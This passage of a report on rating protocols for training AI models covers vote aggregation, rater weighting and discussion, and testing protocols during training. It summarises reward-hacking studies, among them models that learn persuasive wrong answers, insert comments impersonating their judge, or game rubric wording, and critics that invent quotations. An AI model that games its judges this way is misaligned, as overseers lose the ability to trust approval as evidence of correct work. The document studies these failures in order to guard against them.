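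Real raters don't improve steadily with more time, and once extra time stops helping, a second opinion may help more. The model illustrates the risk of splitting a budget among so many raters that none of them has time to check anything.

### Choosing a rule

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* lists other ways to combine verdicts besides majority voting: requiring unanimity, and discarding tied items or giving them to another rater. The table compares several rules for five raters who err independently on each output. Each rater accepts 80 per cent of right answers, 40 per cent of ordinary wrong ones and 70 per cent of persuasive wrong ones. The expert in the last row accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 12 per cent of wrong ones, whether or not they are persuasive.

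| Rule | Right answers accepted | Ordinary wrong answers accepted | Persuasive wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Majority of five | 94% | 32% | 84% |
| At least four of five | 74% | 9% | 53% |
| All five | 33% | 1% | 17% |
| Expert decides 3–2 splits | 97% | 16% | 58% |

Unanimity gives the best protection against persuasive answers but rejects two thirds of the right ones. It may suit a small collection of outputs that must be correct, such as answers to medical questions, if the developer can accept discarding most candidates. Requiring four votes gives less protection but rejects fewer right answers. Sending split votes to an expert improves on a simple majority in every column, but the expert has to judge 26 per cent of the right answers and 44 to 58 per cent of the wrong ones.

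### Weighting raters by their accuracy

A developer who knows that some raters are better than others can give their votes more weight. The standard method dates from 1979, when the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed it for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). It gives each rater two accuracies, one for right outputs and one for wrong outputs, and estimates them as follows:

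1. Software takes the majority verdict on each output as a first guess at the truth.
2. For each rater, it estimates how often they accept outputs that currently seem right, and how often they accept outputs that currently seem wrong.
3. It uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each output is right.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In step 3, each vote multiplies the odds that the output is right. Suppose Ana accepts 90 per cent of right outputs and 20 per cent of wrong ones, so her rejection multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. Four other raters each accept 80 per cent of right outputs and 60 per cent of wrong ones, so each of their acceptances multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. If the odds start even and only Ana rejects the output, her vote outweighs the other four, and the odds end at about 0.4 to 1, or a 28 per cent chance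 that the output is right.

The method can work without gold labels because raters who make more errors tend to disagree more with other people, as *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) explains. But it fails when most raters share a mistake. In the question about the car, seven of ten raters chose 45 km/h, so the method would start by treating that answer as correct. If the same seven people kept making the same mistake on similar questions, the method would rate the three who chose 40 km/h as less reliable and give their votes less weight.

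The calculation in step 3 also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Zhang and Martinez tested a related method on repeated ratings by AI models, where that assumption fails badly. The method underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, and its 95 per cent range for the false acceptance rate never included the value calculated from human labels. For Kohli's nine judges, the Dawid-Skene method was right 70.7 per cent of the time on the main collection, slightly less often than a simple majority vote.

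It is safer to take the rates in step 2 from known-answer items, including some that are convincing but wrong, so that raters who resist persuasion get credit for it. This still can't supply knowledge that no rater has. When Kohli weighted the judges by their accuracy on known-answer items, their combined accuracy rose only from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to choose the voting rule. Across eight collections of factual claims, this led them to a plain majority vote every time.

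### Why split votes miss the worst cases

Raters disagree less as an answer gets more persuasive, even if it is hard to judge, so sending only split votes to an expert can miss answers that fool most raters. With five independent raters, an answer that has a 70 per cent chance of fooling each one produces a 3–2 split in 44 per cent of cases. If the chance is 90 per cent, the vote splits 3–2 in only 8 per cent of cases, and at least four raters accept the answer in 92 per cent.

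Sasahara, Naito and Fujie point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) that a unanimously wrong panel looks exactly like a unanimously right one. Unanimous mistakes are rare when raters are independent and usually right, but correlated errors make them more common. A split does not reliably indicate failure either. In their model, 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time will have at least two dissenters in about 61 per cent of cases, although the majority is almost always right.

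A developer should therefore also send the expert a random sample of outputs that every rater accepted. If 5 per cent of these outputs are wrong, a sample of 60 will include at least one wrong output 95 per cent of the time. The results show how far the developer can trust unanimous votes, and any wrong outputs the expert finds can become new check items. Errors in outputs the expert doesn't see will remain uncorrected.

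### Making raters' errors differ

The simplest step is to keep raters from seeing each other's votes. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) compared two ways for a team to mark objects in aerial and satellite images. A majority vote of people working independently was more accurate than having one person mark the image and others check it in turn, perhaps because reviewers hesitated to remove a colleague's marks. But independent work did not reduce the number of missed objects, probably because the same objects were hard for everyone to see.

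Private votes don't help if all the raters read the same misleading text, so the developer can also vary what they see. For an answer about a long document, one rater could get the model's quotations while another gets the results of a separate search. If the answer is a program, one rater could run it on difficult inputs while another reads the code. Raters can come from different fields, so a physicist and a statistician judge the same argument.

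A particularly useful variation is to have one rater judge the answer without seeing its justification. Suppose four raters see the justification and each accept a persuasive wrong answer 70 per cent of the time, while a fifth sees only the answer and accepts it 40 per cent of the time. A simple majority vote would still accept the answer 76 per cent of the time, because the four can outvote the fifth.

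The fifth rater is more useful for deciding which answers need a slower check. The developer can send an answer to that check when the majority accepts it but this rater rejects it. The panel then accepts the persuasive answer outright only 37 per cent of the time and sends it to the check 39 per cent of the time. This also adds work on right answers. If each of the other four raters accepts 80 per cent of those and the fifth accepts 70 per cent, a quarter of right answers go to the check.

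Combining people with an AI judge can help for the same reason. In the DeepMind study, accuracy rose from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent when the majority vote of unassisted people replaced the AI fact-checker's verdict wherever the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less. Giving those people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3 per cent. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

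Raters who look different may still make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a clearer benefit from mixing model families, since errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Even so, its 21 judges provided only as much information as 2.6 independent ones. None of these studies measured whether varying human raters' materials or expertise makes their errors less alike, so a developer who tries this should calculate the error correlation, r, before and after.

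### Should raters discuss their verdicts?

Discussion lets one rater show the others a flaw they missed, but it also lets a confident rater talk them out of a correct verdict. In *DeliChess* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026), people chose one of five moves in a chess puzzle alone, discussed the puzzle in a group and chose again. The best move scored 1, the second best 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552 after discussion, but scores improved in only 157 of 321 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114. Groups gained more when their members' first choices varied more in quality.

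Chess may be a favourable case, because players can test a suggested move by working through the replies. Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and panels of AI models on debates about unfamiliar science. In panels of similar judges, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

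The most accurate method for human judges was a weighted vote without discussion. Its accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Single judges improved by 16 points, so most of that 20-point gain probably came from the debate rather than the vote.

AI judges have benefited from discussion in at least one study. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) had groups of three AI reviewers rate 100 papers submitted to a conference. Each group's rating after deliberation was closer to the human reviewers' verdict than the average of its three initial ratings, though the improvement was small.

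Social pressure can also distort human ratings. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants responded to ethical dilemmas aloud, under the influence of other people, and also on a private form. The two answers differed sharply in 56 per cent of cases. A developer who lets raters confer should therefore collect a private vote before and after the discussion, as in staged rating.

It is safer to hold discussions during training than about live outputs. After evaluators of medical summaries for *FactPICO* (2024) discussed their disagreements, they agreed more, including on documents they then rated independently. They may have understood the questions better, but they could also have learned the same mistake. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), crowdworkers discussed disagreements and wrote guidelines for later raters, who could still vote independently.

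Discussion also takes a lot of rater time. The chess groups averaged 3.4 people and took about 19 minutes for three puzzles, or about 21 person-minutes per puzzle. At three minutes per rating, that is enough time for seven independent ratings.

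## Test the protocol while a model is trained against it

A protocol can do well on a fixed set of outputs and still fail when a model is trained against it, because training changes the outputs. If raters accept some kind of wrong answer, training will tend to make the model produce more of it.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters accept 80 per cent of the right ones and 45 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they accept 40 right and 22.5 wrong, so 64 per cent of accepted answers are right. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters accept 70 per cent of them, that share falls to 53 per cent. The approval rate rises from 62.5 to 75 per cent, so a developer who watches only approval will think the model has improved.

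The average false acceptance rate doesn't show how far this can go. Suppose one wrong answer in ten uses a trick that gets it accepted 90 per cent of the time, and raters accept the other wrong answers 40 per cent of the time, which still averages 45 per cent. Suppose also that each round of training makes every kind of answer more or less common in proportion to how often raters accept it:

| Rounds of training | Answers that are right | All answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
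|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62.5% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 81% | 83% |
| 10 | 75% | 82% | 90% |
| 20 | 49% | 85% | 90% |

At first, training removes the unconvincing wrong answers, and correctness rises. After that, nearly all the remaining wrong answers use the trick. Raters accept these more often than right answers, so they gradually replace them. Approval rises throughout. If raters accepted the trick only 75 per cent of the time, training would eventually remove it too. The long-run outcome therefore depends on whether raters accept the model's most convincing wrong answers more often than its right ones. Evaluators can't determine this from a fixed test set, because it doesn't contain tricks the model has yet to discover.

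### Plot approval against correctness

The developer can look for this pattern during a small training run, before committing to a large one:

1. Specialists settle the right answers to a few hundred questions, which the developer keeps out of training.
2. Raters judge other outputs under the protocol, and the developer trains the model on their ratings.
3. At regular intervals, software saves a copy of the model and has it answer the set-aside questions.
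4. Raters judge these answers under the same protocol, mixed with answers from earlier copies so that practice and fatigue affect all copies alike.
5. A separate, slower panel labels each answer right or wrong.
6. The developer plots the reward model's score, the raters' approval and the share of right answers against training time.

The warning sign is that raters' approval keeps rising while correctness stays level or falls. The reward model's score helps locate the fault. If the score rises but raters' approval doesn't, the model being trained has probably found a flaw in the reward model that people don't share. If both rise while correctness doesn't, the flaw is probably in the protocol.

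The direction of the lines matters more than the gap between them. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) that a judge with a fixed bias shifts a whole line up or down but can't make it fall while the other rises. With 300 questions, each point on a line has a margin of error of up to about six percentage points, so the developer should wait for a trend before reacting.

When the warning sign appears, the developer should stop training and return to the saved copy of the model with the most right answers. It should then read the wrong answers that raters have started to accept and find out what made them convincing. If those answers quote a source out of context, for instance, raters need to see more of the source. After changing the protocol, the developer collects new ratings that include these answers, retrains the reward model and resumes training. The panel's labels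 should stay out of training, or the model may learn to exploit the panel's weaknesses too.

### Prover-verifier games, tested on people

Few experiments have trained a model against a judging design and then measured the effect on people. Wen and colleagues did so with flawed rewards. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* reports another, the OpenAI experiment that produced the "sneaky" maths solutions described earlier. Its main aim was to make a model's solutions easier to check, so the model (the prover) also had a "helpful" role, in which it earned reward for correct solutions that the small checking model (the verifier) scored highly. After each round, the researchers added both kinds of solution to the verifier's training data, so a trick that had worked once would usually stop working.

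In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements under a short time limit. They saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions and got no feedback on their accuracy. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them about as accurately as solutions from before the training, although the model now solved many more problems.

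Ordinary training on right answers made the model better still at maths, but its solutions became long and hard to follow. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. The reward did not include raters' approval, so a model can become hard to judge even without an incentive to persuade. The game kept the solutions checkable but achieved only half the gain in performance.

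The evidence on persuasion is weaker. The pilot study of the sneaky solutions had only ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their accuracy. The pilot also included a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, and the researchers retrained the verifier after each round. Human accuracy on this prover's solutions did not change significantly. Retraining the verifier may not be enough to help people if the reward ignores correctness, though a flawed pilot can't establish this.

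The game also requires known answers, which limits its use on the questions where developers most need human raters. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) addresses the lost performance by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution to be easier to check. This method improved legibility without reducing accuracy, but the paper leaves tests on people to future work.

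### Training against a critic, tested on AI judges

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. When the judge saw only the solution, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and about 90 per cent of its outputs contained them by the time training was 30 per cent complete.

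In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent with training on the right answers. It then stayed near its peak with further training, which is more useful than the two-point gain because a developer without gold labels can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

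The critic also needed constraints. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The critic soon stopped following instructions to confirm correct solutions, because its reward favoured attacking them. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations. A protocol that shows critiques to human raters should therefore limit their length and have software check their quotations from the start.

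Some simpler designs did not help. Showing the judge two solutions to compare led the model to exploit the judge faster, which fits the finding by Tripathi and colleagues that attractive features sway comparisons more than separate scores. Asking for short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Using a critic that did not learn alongside the model worked no better than using no critic, so a developer who relies on a good but fixed critic may find that it stops helping. Training both the solver and critic roles takes longer, partly because only half of the examples train the model to solve problems.

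*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes an earlier experiment in which debaters argued about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a GPT-4 model adjusted to imitate human judges. Its accuracy rose by four points as the debaters became better at winning, but did not rise when advisers learned to argue for one answer without an opponent. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before training, while the one-sided advisers quoted less and repeated themselves more.

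The debaters' success also carried over to a different AI judge much better than the advisers' did (a correlation of 0.98 against 0.51). This suggests that an inexpensive extra test for any protocol is to show the outputs to a judge that played no part in training. If approval falls sharply, the model has probably learned how to win approval from the training judge in particular.

These results may not apply to human raters. Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgements through debate but weaker AI models did not, so tests with AI judges may understate how much debate helps people. They may also miss forms of persuasion that work only on people.

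### Models that learn the wording of a rubric

Several 2026 papers trained models on rubrics for tasks with no single right answer. AI judges supplied both the rewards and the measurements in all the experiments below.

Yang and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with an inexpensive judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much scored the model's answers to new questions. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's kept rising to 72 per cent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A developer who looked only at the training judge's scores would have kept the worse model.

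In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger judges check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With a weak training judge on medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training, while with a strong training judge it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

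The judge's mistakes were of three kinds, each about equally common. It gave credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or mentioned the right topic without making the right claim. Human raters could plausibly make the same mistakes, so each criterion should contain only one requirement, and raters should mark the words in the answer that satisfy it.

A strong judge did not fix the gaps in the rubric. Judges using the medical rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without it the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 per cent of the rubric's weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9 per cent to errors it should avoid. It is easier to list the facts that belong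 in a good answer than all the ways an answer can go wrong.

The damage depends on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a model trained on rubrics for clinical consultations wrote four times as much as before. Two judges who were not given the rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. But in dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the trained model.

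Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Dropping criteria at random. Yang and colleagues left out 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so the model couldn't count on any one of them. This costs nothing extra. On science questions it raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to about 57 per cent, but the score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak.
- Using better judges. A stronger judge reduced false credit in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against judges that reason before scoring learned outputs that fooled other strong judges as well.
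- Changing the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors.
- Writing criteria for each comparison. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, generate criteria from the differences between two answers and add checks that software can run. They report steady gains over an ordinary reward model, though the result on comparisons in the maths experiment is a reason to test this design under long training.
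- Stopping earlier. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely the model's ordinary answers resembled those it gave with the rubric in its instructions. This measure needs no judge, and it peaked within 100 training steps of the stronger judges' score in every run.

An independent check is still necessary even with these remedies. For human raters, a simple one is to have a separate group who haven't seen the rubric compare answers from before and after training.

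### A protocol for a question-answering project

Suppose a model answers factual questions from supplied documents, and half of its answers are right. General raters cost $15 an hour and specialists $90. The developer could combine the measures in this order:

1. Software hides the model's name, sets the justification aside and checks that each quotation appears in the source. This costs 5 cents per answer.
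2. A rater spends four minutes judging the answer against the quotations and the text around them, which costs $1. The rater accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones.
3. The rater spends two minutes on a short critique, then keeps or changes the verdict. This costs 50 cents, plus 10 cents for the critic model. It corrects 40 per cent of the mistaken acceptances but also overturns 5 per cent of the correct ones.
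4. A second rater does the same work independently for $1.50. The two raters' errors correlate at one third.
5. If the raters disagree, a specialist decides in 20 minutes for $30, accepting 90 per cent of right answers and 12 per cent of wrong ones.

All these costs and error rates are assumptions. Known-answer items would add about a tenth to the raters' time. The table removes one measure at a time, starting from the end, and the last row is a two-minute rating of the full output:

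| Protocol | Cost per usable verdict | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps | $9.75 | 86% | 11% | 89% |
| Discard split verdicts instead of paying a specialist | $4.04 | 84% | 10% | 89% |
| One rater, with a critique | $1.65 | 76% | 18% | 81% |
| One rater, without a critique | $1.05 | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Quick rating of the full output | $0.50 | 80% | 45% | 64% |

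A project that is short of money should first stop paying the specialist to decide split verdicts. The raters disagree on 22 per cent of answers, and discarding these more than halves the cost per verdict with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the discarded answers are probably the hardest ones, so the model learns less from hard answers. A project meant to improve answers to hard questions should therefore keep the specialist.

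The second rater should be cut next, because it adds $2.39 per verdict for a gain of eight points in the last column, while the critique gains about as much for 60 cents and the checked passages gain slightly more for 55 cents. This order depends on the assumptions. If the critique corrected only 10 per cent of mistaken acceptances, it would raise the last column by just one point and should be cut before the second rater.

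If the budget has to be cut, the test during training should be cut last. Settling 300 questions at $30 each costs $9,000, and the developer can reuse the answers for every saved copy of the model. For each copy, having two raters judge its 300 answers costs about $945, and comparing those answers with the settled ones, at a minute each, costs another $75. The total for six copies is about $15,000, compared with about $81,000 for 20,000 usable verdicts without the specialist. A smaller budget could cover three copies instead of six.

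The table's error rates describe the model before training, so the test also shows when they are out of date. If the model learns to make mistakes that the critic misses, the critique will add work without catching them, and the developer should reconsider which measure to drop.
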